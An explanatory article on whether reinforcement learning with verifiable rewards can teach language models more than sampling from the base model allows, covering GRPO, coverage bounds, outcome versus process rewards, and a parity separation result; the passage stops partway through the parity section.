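# When reinforcement learning on final answers can learn what sampling from the base model cannot efficiently find

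## Background: what it means to go beyond sampling from the base model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a late stage in the training of large language models. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and training then raises the probability of the attempts that passed. Most current "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, get part of their skill from RLVR. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model trained this way, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose single-attempt accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

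Researchers disagree about whether a gain like this means the model acquired something new or just produces solutions more often that it could already produce. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists the question as open, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes it as debated.

A base model can literally produce the correct solution to any problem, because it gives every token some positive probability at every position. The useful question is how many samples that would take. A trained model goes beyond sampling from the base model when it reliably solves a problem on which a feasible number of base-model samples would contain no correct answer.

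"Feasible" has no agreed definition, and papers differ widely in where they set the threshold. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, count a problem as out of reach if 128 samples all fail, which puts the success rate below roughly 2.3% with 95% confidence. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, follow the usual convention in theory and count a problem as within reach if the probability of a correct response shrinks no faster than polynomially with the response's length. They count it as out of reach if the model does hardly better than uniform guessing, whose success probability shrinks exponentially with length. A problem that the base model solves once in 500 tries would usually be out of reach by the first definition but within reach by the second.

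### The terms

The base model is the model at the start of reinforcement learning. It may already have been fine-tuned. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning first. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), reinforcement learning started from a model that had already been instruction-tuned on mathematics, so the abilities it gained from that tuning count as the base model's.

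For a prompt $x$, the base model gives each response $y$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. A reasoning model's response consists of a chain of thought, which is the intermediate tokens it writes first, and a final answer. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, with $r=1$ if it is correct and $r=0$ if not. A process reward also scores the intermediate steps.

Policy-gradient methods use rewards to update the model's parameters. The simplest, REINFORCE, samples a response and moves the parameters in the direction $r\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, which makes the response more likely if it earned a reward and does nothing otherwise. Practical versions subtract a baseline from $r$. The difference, called the advantage, is positive if the response did better than expected and negative if it did worse. Liu and colleagues explain that subtracting the baseline makes the gradient estimate less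 noisy without biasing it.

*DeepSeekMath* introduced the variant that most of this literature uses, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It takes its baseline from the samples themselves. For each prompt GRPO draws a group of $G$ responses and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

DeepSeek-R1-Zero used groups of $G=16$ responses. If only one response in such a group is correct, it gets an advantage of about 3.9, and each of the fifteen wrong ones gets about −0.26.

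A single sample answers a given prompt correctly with some probability $p$. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ samples is correct. For one problem, its expected value is $1-(1-p)^k$. When $p$ is small, this is about 63% at $k=1/p$ and about 95% at $k=3/p$.

Coverage, the amount of probability the base model gives to good responses, extends the idea to a whole distribution of prompts. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines it precisely using a reference policy that answers well. It measures the fraction of responses drawn from the reference policy to which the base model gives at least $N$ times less probability than the reference policy does. The smaller this fraction, the better the coverage, and the safer it is to rely on about $N$ samples from the base model to contain a good response.

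Sharpening means moving probability towards good responses that the base model already produces with non-negligible probability. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) formally defined the term for a narrower process, which has no outside checker and can use the model's own log-probability for a response as the score. People debating RLVR use the term more loosely, and by "good" they mean correct according to the checker.

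### One prompt in isolation

Suppose training consists of a single prompt that the base model answers correctly with probability $p$. The first correct answer takes $1/p$ attempts on average, and every reward before it is zero. REINFORCE multiplies its update by the reward, so the update is zero too. In GRPO, when every answer in a group fails, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy gradient vanishes. Every attempt up to the first success is therefore a sample from the unchanged base model, and reinforcement learning on that prompt is so far equivalent to repeated sampling. After the first success, the probability of a correct answer can rise quickly, but by then plain sampling would have found the answer as well.

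Real runs give any one prompt very few chances. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training went through its questions 1.6 times with 16 samples each time, which works out at about 26 attempts per question. A question with $p=1/1000$ would get through that without a single correct answer about 97% of the time. (The training also included a reward for correct formatting, so a group of wrong answers could still produce a gradient, though only one that teaches formatting.)

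Groups without a correct answer are common. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) tracked them while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with groups of 16. The share of groups with no correct answer fell from nearly 45% early in the run to about 35% at the end. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) filters out prompts that produce such groups, along with those that the model always solves. This saves computation, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed group size, hard prompts will mostly yield no signal and drop out, which tilts training towards problems of medium difficulty.

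A model can learn something from a group of answers that are all wrong. Feng and colleagues propose a version of GRPO that penalises wrong answers more heavily the more confident the model was in them, and it outperformed standard GRPO in their tests. How much this weakens the one-prompt argument depends on how the model's probability is spread across wrong answers. If the model puts 90% on one mistake, suppressing it could make every other answer, including the correct one, up to ten times likelier. If the probability is spread over a million different mistakes, ruling out sixteen of them barely changes the chance of a correct answer.

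Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a formal counterpart to the $1/p$ scaling in a simplified linear model. For prompts on which the base model gives the correct response probability $\alpha$, a policy-gradient method can raise this probability to $1-\varepsilon$ with a number of reward queries that grows as $1/\alpha+1/\varepsilon$. This number is close to the best possible in the worst case.

### Twenty steps

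If reinforcement learning can teach the model to solve problems that the base model almost never solves, it must do so through training on other prompts. If a problem requires 20 correct steps and the base model gets each step right with probability 0.5, independently of the others, it solves the problem with probability $0.5^{20}\approx 9.5\times10^{-7}$, or about once in a million samples. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's entire training run drew about 5.3 million samples. If all of them had been drawn from the base model on problems of this kind, about five would have been correct.

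Suppose we now train the model on four-step problems that use the same operations. The base model solves one in sixteen of them, so a GRPO group of 16 contains at least one correct answer to reinforce nearly two thirds of the time. If this training raises the accuracy of each step to 0.95, the model then solves the 20-step problem with probability $0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$, even though it was never rewarded on a problem of that length.

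| Accuracy per step | Success on 4 steps | Success on 20 steps | Samples per correct 20-step answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6% | 0.0001% | about 1,050,000 |
| 0.70 | 24% | 0.08% | about 1,250 |
| 0.80 | 41% | 1.2% | about 87 |
| 0.90 | 66% | 12% | about 8 |
| 0.95 | 81% | 36% | about 3 |

The intermediate rows also matter because at a step accuracy of 0.8, about one in six groups of 16 contains a correct 20-step answer, and from around there the long problems begin to produce rewards. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analyse this kind of effect in a small transformer trained on mixed lengths, where progress on easier problems makes slightly harder ones learnable.

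Wang and colleagues make the same argument with five steps. If accuracy on each step rises from 0.3 to 0.7, success on the whole problem rises from 0.24% to about 17%. They tested this by training language models on single operations in artificial algebraic systems and then giving them problems that chain two to five operations. Of the problems the base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% rose to a success rate of at least one in eight. Chains of at most five operations and a cut-off of 128 samples don't test success rates near one in a million, so the experiment supports the mechanism more than the size of the effect. The assumption that steps are independent held up reasonably well, since the product of the measured step accuracies correlated with success on the whole problem at between 0.69 and 0.96.

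This is plainly sharpening at the level of a single step, since the base model already took the correct step with probability one half. But the base model produced the full 20-step solution only about once in a million samples, so learning it isn't sharpening unless that probability counts as non-negligible. Some of the disagreement about RLVR seems to come from describing the same event at these two levels.

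All of the gain in the example comes from transfer between prompts, which requires the same step skill to work on both short and long problems. Transfer can fail if the base model solves four-step problems by recalling whole patterns, because reward then strengthens the recall without improving the step skill. It can also fail if long problems require something that short ones never exercise, such as carrying an intermediate result across many lines. Small drops in per-step accuracy greatly reduce success on long problems. If that accuracy reaches 0.95 on short problems but only 0.85 within long ones, success on 20 steps is about 4% rather than 36%. Transfer can also be negative. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Llama and Gemma models lost accuracy on some single operations they had previously mastered, although they improved on most.

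### Beyond the base model, compared with what?

Researchers compare reinforcement learning with at least four alternatives: greedy decoding of the base model, repeated sampling on the same problem with a checker, any algorithm that makes polynomially many queries to the base model and the checker, and more supervised training. A separation is a proof that one method succeeds with polynomial resources where a specific alternative needs exponential resources, and it applies only to that alternative. In the 20-step example as it stands, reinforcement learning beats repeated sampling on the same problem but none of the other alternatives.

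Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each position. It may be the strongest of the four baselines here, even though it returns only one answer. Suppose each step is one token, and the base model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and each of ten wrong tokens a probability of 0.05. The correct token is then always the most likely, so greedy decoding always solves the problem that random sampling solves once in a million. When the correct token's probability is below 0.5, greedy decoding can instead fail every time. For example, if the correct token has probability 0.45 and a single wrong token has 0.55, greedy decoding always picks the wrong one.

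An improvement over greedy decoding is weak evidence of new ability. Huang, Block and colleagues drew 50 samples from each of several models, kept the one with the highest probability under that model, and often beat greedy decoding without training or a checker. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* recounts work by Karan and Du (2025), who sampled from the base model's distribution raised to a power, which favours responses that were already likely, and reported results close to GRPO's on a standard mathematics benchmark. In the version of the example with ten scattered mistakes, cubing the probabilities would raise step accuracy from 0.5 to 0.99 without training.

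Pass@k measures repeated sampling with a checker, which is probably what most people have in mind when they claim that the base model could already do something. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) states the usual reading: if previously unsolved problems become solvable under the same large sampling budget, the boundary of the model's capacity has moved. This comparison favors the base model by giving it a checker at test time, which the trained model does without. It also puts the base model at a disadvantage, because sampling needs about $1/p$ attempts on every new problem. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of sampling to succeed, but for GRPO they write only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary". The 20-step example supports their caution, because the base model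 has hopeless coverage of the long problem, yet its adequate coverage of the short ones was enough for training to succeed.

A far stronger comparison for reinforcement learning is the class of algorithms limited only to polynomially many queries to the base model. Such an algorithm may give the model any prompt, including shorter problems, and do any computation between queries. A run of outcome-reward training that stays within this limit is itself such an algorithm, so no proof can show that reinforcement learning efficiently solves a problem that the whole class cannot. But a proof that no algorithm in the class can solve a problem also applies to reinforcement learning, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a worst-case bound of this kind. The 20-step problem can also be solved within the class with few queries and no training. An algorithm can ask the base model for each step 25 times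 and keep the most frequent reply before going on to the next step. If the mistakes are scattered, these 500 short queries will nearly always solve the problem.

The effect of more supervised training depends heavily on where the data come from. With worked solutions from an outside source, supervised training can do more than reinforcement learning. On the task that Huang, Wen and colleagues study, outcome rewards give a near-random model an almost flat gradient once compositions reach a certain length. Supervised training provably learns compositions beyond that length, because the worked solutions supply the intermediate states.

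Without outside solutions, the natural alternative to reinforcement learning is rejection fine-tuning, which samples responses from the model, keeps those the checker accepts, and trains on them as if they were worked examples. With a reward of 0 or 1 and no baseline, the REINFORCE update is exactly a supervised training step on the correct samples, and the wrong samples contribute nothing. Rejection fine-tuning that draws fresh samples after every small update is therefore REINFORCE. The remaining differences between rejection fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are how often the model resamples and whether wrong answers are penalized, as they are in GRPO whenever a group contains both correct and wrong answers. In the example, rejection fine-tuning on four-step problems should raise step accuracy for the same reason that reinforcement learning does. The pipeline for the full DeepSeek-R1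 model, the successor to R1-Zero, uses both methods. It follows a first round of reinforcement learning with rejection sampling and supervised fine-tuning, then runs a second round of reinforcement learning.

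## The barrier: when outcome rewards cannot take a model past its base

In the 20-step example, reinforcement learning outperformed repeated sampling because training on short problems improved a skill that the long problems also needed. Without such a link between problems, training can leave a model close to where it started. Several theorems give conditions under which this happens, and anyone who claims that outcome rewards taught a model something out of its reach must show that those conditions did not hold.

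### Extracting what the base model already knows

Huang and colleagues study the case with no outside checker. The reward for a response is the base model's own log-probability for it, and the goal is a model that reliably produces $y^*(x)$, the most probable response under the base model. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case. Sampling may almost never produce it, and greedy decoding can miss it.

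They call a trained model $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if it gives $y^*(x)$ a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts. A $\delta$ below one half is enough for most purposes, because if a whole response has probability above one half, so does each of its tokens given the ones before it, and greedy decoding will find it.

The learner in their framework draws $n$ prompts, samples $N$ base-model responses to each, and looks up the probability of every response it sampled. Its cost is the total number of samples, $m=nN$. The quantity that governs this cost is a coverage coefficient,

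$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

which is the average number of samples needed to see the target response once. Huang and colleagues prove that for a worst-case class $\Pi$ of possible base models, all with coverage coefficients of order $C$ or less, any learner needs at least

$$m\gtrsim\frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,(1+\log(C/\epsilon))}$$

samples. The cost therefore grows almost in proportion to $C$. A very simple method nearly achieves this bound when $\delta$ is a constant: sample many responses per prompt, keep the likeliest one, and fine-tune on it.

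Since $C_{\text{cov}}$ averages $1/\pi$, a few prompts with very small $\pi$ can dominate it. Suppose the base model gives the target response with probability 0.5 on 99% of prompts and with probability $0.5^{20}$ on the remaining 1%. It produces the target about half the time overall, but its coverage coefficient is about 10,500.

This bound doesn't apply directly to RLVR. A checker adds information from outside the model and rewards correct responses, which may not be the most likely ones. The bound also assumes that the learner samples only from the frozen base model, whereas GRPO samples from a model that changes as it trains. Huang and colleagues show that a method that samples from its updated model and deliberately explores can work without good coverage if the class of models has enough helpful structure.

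### Sampling from any policy along the way

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a coverage bound that survives both changes. An outside source scores the responses, and the learner can sample from updated policies as well as from the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The learner tries to maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model, a standard measure of how far the trained policy has drifted. The policies it can choose from have the form

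$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta\big),$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a fixed vector of $d$ features describing the response. This form is general enough to include a language model in which training adjusts only the last layer.

The KL penalty limits what training can achieve, even with perfect search. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy $\pi^*_\beta$ can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. Training without the penalty has no such limit. If the base model gives an answer once in a million samples, and that answer earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0, the optimal policy gives it 99.8% of the time at $\beta=0.05$ but only 2.2% of the time at $\beta=0.1$.

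Foster and colleagues define the coverage coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}(\pi^*_\beta)$ as the largest ratio between a response's probability under the optimal policy and its probability under the base model. The coefficient is roughly the number of base-model samples needed to find a high-reward response.

They then give the learner what they call a strong sampling oracle. In each query, the learner chooses a prompt and any parameter $\theta$, and receives one sample from $\pi_\theta$ along with that sample's features. This is generous, because the learner can jump to any policy in the class, while a real training run has to reach a new $\theta$ through updates. But the learner doesn't know a response's features until it has sampled that response.

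The theorem counts samples and scored responses separately. With $Y$ possible responses, rewards scaled to a range of 1 and coverage coefficients of up to $C^*$, the learner must either have at least $Y/8$ responses scored, which amounts to brute force, or draw at least

$$\Omega\!\left(\min\{e^{\beta^2d/2},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;C^*\}\right)$$

samples.

The proof uses a single prompt with only one good response, $y^*$. The base model rarely gives $y^*$, and an updated policy $\pi_\theta$ hardly does better unless $\theta$ points almost exactly in the right direction, $\theta^*$. The learner can try different directions, but the share that are close enough to $\theta^*$ is exponentially small in the dimension $d$. It can instead sample from the base model until it gets $y^*$, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}(\pi^*_\beta)$ draws.

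Poor coverage increases how much the learner must sample, but the number of scored responses can stay small. Foster and colleagues cite XPO, an earlier algorithm by Xie and colleagues (2024) that needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ scored responses to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, however bad the coverage. But XPO has to solve a non-convex optimisation problem at each step, and nobody has shown that this can be done in polynomial time. Foster and colleagues' exploration algorithm also keeps the number of scored responses small, and the amount of sampling it needs is polynomial in the coverage coefficient.

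The construction has only one prompt, so the model has no easier prompts to learn from. The theorem is in effect a rigorous version of the one-prompt argument, strengthened to allow sampling from any policy in the class. It does not settle whether training on other prompts could help.

### A linear model with many prompts

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu do consider a whole distribution of prompts. A response in their model is a sequence of $N$ tokens, each from an alphabet of $k$ symbols, and the model writes it one token at a time with probabilities

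$$p_w(y_i\mid x,y_{1:i-1})\propto\exp\langle w,\phi(x,y_{1:i-1},y_i)\rangle.$$

The feature map $\phi$ is frozen, so training changes only the weight vector $w$. $\phi$ is analogous to everything in a transformer below its final layer. Each prompt $x$ has exactly one correct response $y^*(x)$, and only that sequence earns the outcome reward.

They also assume that there is a weight vector $w^*$ of length 1 that, for every prompt and position, scores the correct next token at least $\gamma$ higher than any wrong one, provided that the tokens before it are correct. This is the margin assumption. Because the features have length at most 1, $\gamma$ measures how cleanly they separate correct tokens from wrong ones, and a smaller $\gamma$ makes the problem harder.

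Training uses REINFORCE without a baseline, so every update is either zero or a supervised step on the correct response. The responses come from a behaviour policy $q_t$, which can be the base model, the current model or a mixture. On average, a prompt therefore contributes the loss

$$-\,q_t(y^*\mid x)\,\log p_w(y^*\mid x),$$

which is the ordinary supervised loss multiplied by the chance that sampling finds the answer. With frozen features this loss is convex in $w$, so the standard analysis of online gradient descent limits how much of it can build up over $T$ steps. For a step size that shrinks when the gradient is large, and for a randomly chosen step $\tau$, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu obtain

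$$\mathbb{E}\big[q_\tau(y^*\mid x)\,(1-p_{w_\tau}(y^*\mid x))\big]\lesssim\frac{\log^2(NkT\gamma^2)}{\gamma^2T}.$$

The left side of this inequality multiplies the trained model's error on a prompt by the chance of having sampled the answer. If that chance is practically zero, the inequality can hold even if the trained model gets the prompt wrong every time.

To get a guarantee about accuracy, we have to restrict attention to prompts on which $q_t(y^*\mid x)$ stays at or above some $\alpha$ throughout training. If these prompts make up a share $s_\alpha$ of the distribution, dividing by $\alpha$ and $s_\alpha$ gives their Theorem 3, which puts the trained model's average likelihood of a correct response on these prompts at

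$$1-\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{s_\alpha\,\alpha\,\gamma^2\,T}\right)$$

or higher, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Going from $\alpha=0.5$ to $\alpha=10^{-6}$ multiplies the number of steps by half a million. And because $\alpha$ is the lowest likelihood over the whole run, the guarantee is no better for a prompt that starts out hopeless and becomes easier as the model learns.

They prove a weaker result for a model that starts from the base model and trains only on its own samples. The trained model becomes nearly certain of the correct response on a share of prompts close to the base model's average accuracy. If the base model answers correctly 60% of the time, the trained model would end up nearly certain of the correct response on about 60% of prompts or more. This is a lower bound, so it doesn't rule out a better result.

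### The likelihood quantile

The error over all prompts depends on how the base model's likelihoods are distributed, and particularly on the worst of them. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu summarise this with the likelihood quantile,

$$Q_q(\varepsilon)=\sup\{\alpha:\ \Pr_x[q(y^*\mid x)\le\alpha]\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Roughly, $Q(\varepsilon)$ is the base model's lowest likelihood of giving the correct response after we ignore the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. Suppose $k=10$ and $N=20$, and the base model gives the correct response with probability 0.2 on 90% of prompts but can only guess uniformly on the other 10%, where its chance is $10^{-20}$. Then $Q(0.15)=0.2$, because ignoring the worst 15% of prompts removes all those on which the model guesses. Ignoring only 5% leaves some of them, so $Q(0.05)=10^{-20}$.

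The coverage profile, which Chen and colleagues use in *The Coverage Principle*, contains the same information as the likelihood quantile. When each prompt has a single correct response, the profile gives the fraction of prompts for which that response's likelihood is below a chosen level. The quantile gives the level for a chosen fraction.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu first consider a learner that draws one response per prompt, half the time from the base model $q_0$ and half the time uniformly at random. To bring the overall error down to $\varepsilon$, it needs

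$$T=\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\min\{1/Q_{q_0}(\varepsilon),\,k^N\}}{\gamma^2\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

steps, if we ignore a small adjustment to the argument of $Q$. The $k^N$ is the cost of blind guessing, which is always available as a fallback. In the example, the numerator is 5 for a target error of 15% and $10^{20}$ for a target of 5%.

A better method samples from the current model first. If that response is wrong, it draws up to $m$ further responses from the same mixture, with $m=\min\{1/Q_{q_0}(\varepsilon),k^N\}$. The current model soon gets most prompts right, so relatively few need these extra draws. The number of training prompts falls to about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ and the number of reward queries to about $(m+1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$. The query count now adds $m$ and $1/\varepsilon$ instead of multiplying them, but $m$ is still exponential for the 5% target.

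No algorithm that learns from outcome rewards can avoid this in the worst case. Their Theorem 10 covers any algorithm that can use the base model, choose its responses adaptively and query the outcome reward any number of times. When the base model's likelihood quantile drops sharply, as in the example, every such algorithm needs about $1/(Q_q(\varepsilon)\gamma^2)$ reward queries on some problems, up to logarithmic factors.

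Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that better pre-training cannot, in general, produce a base model with a less extreme quantile. For any supervised method of training the linear base model, there is a distribution of prompts on which $Q_q(\varepsilon)\le k^{-N}$ unless the method uses at least about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ worked examples. With that many examples, supervised training by stochastic gradient descent already reduces the error to about $\varepsilon$ by itself.

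This leaves very little room for reinforcement learning. With $k=10$ and $N=20$ as before, and $\gamma=0.04$, 62,500 worked examples give a base model with an error of about 1%, if we drop constants and logarithms. Ten times as many examples would bring the error to 0.1%. Reaching 0.1% from the 1% model with outcome rewards could take on the order of $10^{22}$ reward queries. Small improvements in the overall error remain possible, since the theorems ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

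### Why solving easy prompts doesn't help with hard ones

Theorem 10 allows training on easy prompts, so its proof has to rule out the approach that worked in the 20-step example. It does this by making every prompt a separate fact.

The construction has a group of easy prompts, a group of hard ones, and two further groups with only two possible answers each. For each easy prompt, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu draw the correct response at random from a short list of $1/\alpha$ sequences, and the base model guesses uniformly from that list. For each hard prompt, they draw the correct response from all $k^N$ sequences, and the base model guesses uniformly among those. All the draws are independent.

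They then give each combination of prompt, position and token its own feature direction, orthogonal to all the others. The ideal weight vector $w^*$ is $\gamma$ times the sum of the directions that belong to correct tokens. When the learner solves an easy prompt, its update changes the weights only along that prompt's directions and one shared direction, which handles the padding at the end of short answers. Answers to hard prompts have no padding, so the model's scores on those prompts stay exactly the same no matter how many easy prompts it solves.

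A different learning algorithm wouldn't do any better, because the answers are independent, so the easy ones carry no information about the hard ones. The learner can only guess, and a wrong guess rules out only that one answer. If $M$ answers are equally likely and the learner gets $l$ guesses, it fails with probability at least $(M-l)/M$. With $M=10^{20}$, the chance that a trillion guesses include the right answer is at most one in a hundred million.

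This also explains why the bound doesn't contradict the finding that XPO needs few scored responses regardless of coverage. In Foster and colleagues' setting, the expected reward is linear in the features, up to a constant for each prompt, so scoring even mediocre responses helps the learner estimate $\theta^*$. With an all-or-nothing reward on an isolated prompt, the learner gets almost no information until it finds the answer.

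The margin limits how many isolated facts there can be. Since $w^*$ has length 1 and each separate direction uses up $\gamma^2$ of its squared length, it has room for about $1/\gamma^2$ directions. A hard prompt takes up $N$ directions, and the construction fits roughly $1/(4N\gamma^2)$ hard prompts, which is seven when $\gamma=0.04$ and $N=20$. The theorem covers only margins below $1/N$.

In the 20-step example, by contrast, the short and long problems share a skill. The margin assumption allows this but doesn't require it, so a worst-case bound must also hold when problems don't share a skill.

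### Checking every step

With process rewards, learning no longer takes exponentially many attempts, even when the prompts are completely isolated. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's version, the learner can check whether every token in a partial response is correct. It first tries a full response from the current model. If that fails, it builds a response one token at a time, drawing candidates for each token until one passes.

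This works like opening a combination lock that clicks at each correct digit. A lock with 20 digits has $10^{20}$ combinations, but someone who can hear the clicks needs at most 10 tries per digit, or 200 in total. In general the worst-case search cost falls from order $k^N$ to order $Nk$. (The guarantee itself allows more tries per token, by a factor that grows with $\log N$, because the learner draws candidates at random and may repeat itself.)

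The base model also needs only a reasonable chance of producing each next token when everything before it is correct, and no longer a reasonable chance of producing the whole response. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define a token-level likelihood quantile, which uses the lowest probability the base model gives the correct token at any position in each response. For uniform guessing, it equals $1/k$ regardless of the response's length. If the correct token has the same probability $p$ at every position, the amount of search needed for a 20-token response is roughly as follows.

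| Probability of each correct token | Outcome reward, $1/p^{20}$ | Process reward, $20/p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (uniform guessing) | $10^{20}$ | 200 |
| 0.5 | about 1,050,000 | 40 |
| 0.9 | about 8 | about 22 |

The process reward loses its advantage once the base model can produce whole correct responses, because the reward then mostly reinforces tokens the model would have gotten right anyway.

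Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu trained a small linear base model to write 128-token responses over an alphabet of 32 symbols, for prompts clustered around 32 centres. On four of the centres, the base model gave the correct response a probability below $10^{-12}$. They then ran 4,000 steps of policy gradient with 1,024 samples per step. With outcome rewards, the likelihood of the correct response stayed near zero on all four centres, while with process rewards the average over the four rose. At the base model's initial likelihoods, the expected total number of correct responses on these centres during the outcome-reward run was below $10^{-6}$. The correct responses followed a partly shared rule, in which each token depended on the previous one in the same way for every prompt, so some transfer was possible in principle, but it was not enough to raise the likelihood on these centres with outcome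 rewards.

All of this assumes a process reward that is always right. Producing one can take a lot of resources, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn one efficiently.

Other theoretical work finds much less difference between outcome and process rewards, because it measures how much data a learner needs to recover a reward model. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that a learner can do this from whole responses with final scores, and that the number of responses needed grows only polynomially with their length. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu point out that this doesn't contradict their bound, because a learner that has recovered the reward model may still have to query it exponentially many times to find a response with a high reward.

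Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that must collect their own data. If a single distribution of data covers reasonably well everything that the policies being considered might do, the learner can succeed from final rewards in polynomially many attempts, and step-by-step rewards can save only a polynomial factor. They also construct environments in which learning from final rewards takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step-by-step rewards. The combination lock is of this second kind. If the learner considers every possible sequence, no single distribution covers them all well, because each of the $k^N$ sequences would need a non-negligible share of the probability.

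### A measurement on Qwen3-8B

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also looked for the barrier in real language models. They compared Qwen3-8B-Base with its post-trained version, Qwen3-8B, on the 500 mathematics problems in Math500. For each problem, they sampled 64 responses from each model and used the fraction that were correct to estimate the likelihood. The post-trained model had the higher likelihood quantile when $\varepsilon$ was large enough, but below some threshold of $\varepsilon$, both models had a quantile of zero. They interpret this as a sign that post-training could not help the model solve problems that the base model had almost no chance of solving.

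The measurement is compatible with that interpretation but gives it little support. If a model fails all 64 attempts on even one problem in 500, its estimated quantile is zero for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.2%. Two models that each have a few such failures will therefore both show zeros at the low end, even if they fail on different problems. Testing for a barrier would require checking, problem by problem, whether the post-trained model solves any that the base model never solved.

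Sixty-four samples are also too few to show that a problem is hopeless. A model with a 4% chance of success per sample fails all 64 times about 7% of the time, and 4% is nowhere near exponentially small. The comparison also isn't really a test of outcome rewards, because according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the smaller models in the family, including the 8B model, got their reasoning ability mainly through distillation from larger Qwen3 models.

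### How much the worst case settles

The lower bounds show that no method can succeed on every problem that fits their assumptions. They don't show that mathematics or programming problems are among the bad cases, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. Training on one algebra problem surely changes what a language model does on another, whereas the hard prompts in Theorem 10 share nothing with the other prompts. In practice, training also usually updates the whole network, which can change the features, so problems with unrelated features in the base model may come to share some.

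The barrier also depends heavily on the assumption that only one response is correct. In the linear model, the entire sequence must match to earn an outcome reward, whereas a checker for a mathematics problem normally tests only the final answer. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniform guess is right once in a thousand times, regardless of the length of the working. Rewards on such problems are therefore far more common than $k^{-N}$. But some of them go to lucky guesses, and reinforcing a lucky guess needn't teach the model how to solve anything.

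The theorems establish that the length of a problem and the correctness of its final answer are not enough to prove that outcome rewards succeed where sampling from the base model fails. Such a proof has to assume something more, such as features that easy and hard problems share. Chen and colleagues write in *The Coverage Principle* that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed are not known.

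## Parity with rare worked solutions: a separation from next-token prediction

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, prove that reinforcement learning can succeed on a task where pre-training alone fails. They avoid the worst case by assuming that the pre-training data contain complete worked solutions, though these may be rare. They consider this a natural view of internet text, even for very hard tasks.

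The task is parity. The input is $d$ bits $x_1,\dots,x_d$, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the answer is their product, which is $-1$ when the number of $-1$s is odd. A fraction $p_{\text{cot}}$ of the training sequences contain the running products $x_1,\ x_1x_2,\ x_1x_2x_3$ and so on up to the answer, followed by an end marker. The rest contain only the answer and the end marker. For the input $(+1,-1,-1,+1,-1)$, the long form is $+1,-1,+1,+1,-1$ and the short form is $-1$, each followed by the end marker.

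### Why only the long form is easy to learn

Each token in the long form is the previous running product times the next input bit, so the model only has to learn to multiply two numbers. To produce the short form, the model must use all $d$ bits at once. Flipping any one of them flips the answer, so a model that uses all but one of the bits still does no better than a coin toss. This makes the short form hard to learn by gradient descent, which normally works by improving a partial solution.

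Parity is hard for only some learners. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) describes the standard algorithm, which treats the examples as linear equations over the two-element field and solves them. But *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that algorithms that receive only noisy averages over the data can do little better than try every possible subset of bits, and that gradient descent has the same limitation when its gradients aren't accurate enough. This argument assumes the subset is unknown, but the task here always uses all the bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the argument doesn't explain why a single fixed parity is hard, although in practice the full parity is no easier for gradient methods to learn.

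A model trained on the mixture therefore learns the long form but not the short one. It also learns how common each form is, so it writes a correct long solution with probability $p_{\text{cot}}$ and otherwise guesses. Its accuracy when sampled is $(1+p_{\text{cot}})/2$, or 62.5% at $p_{\text{cot}}=0.25$.

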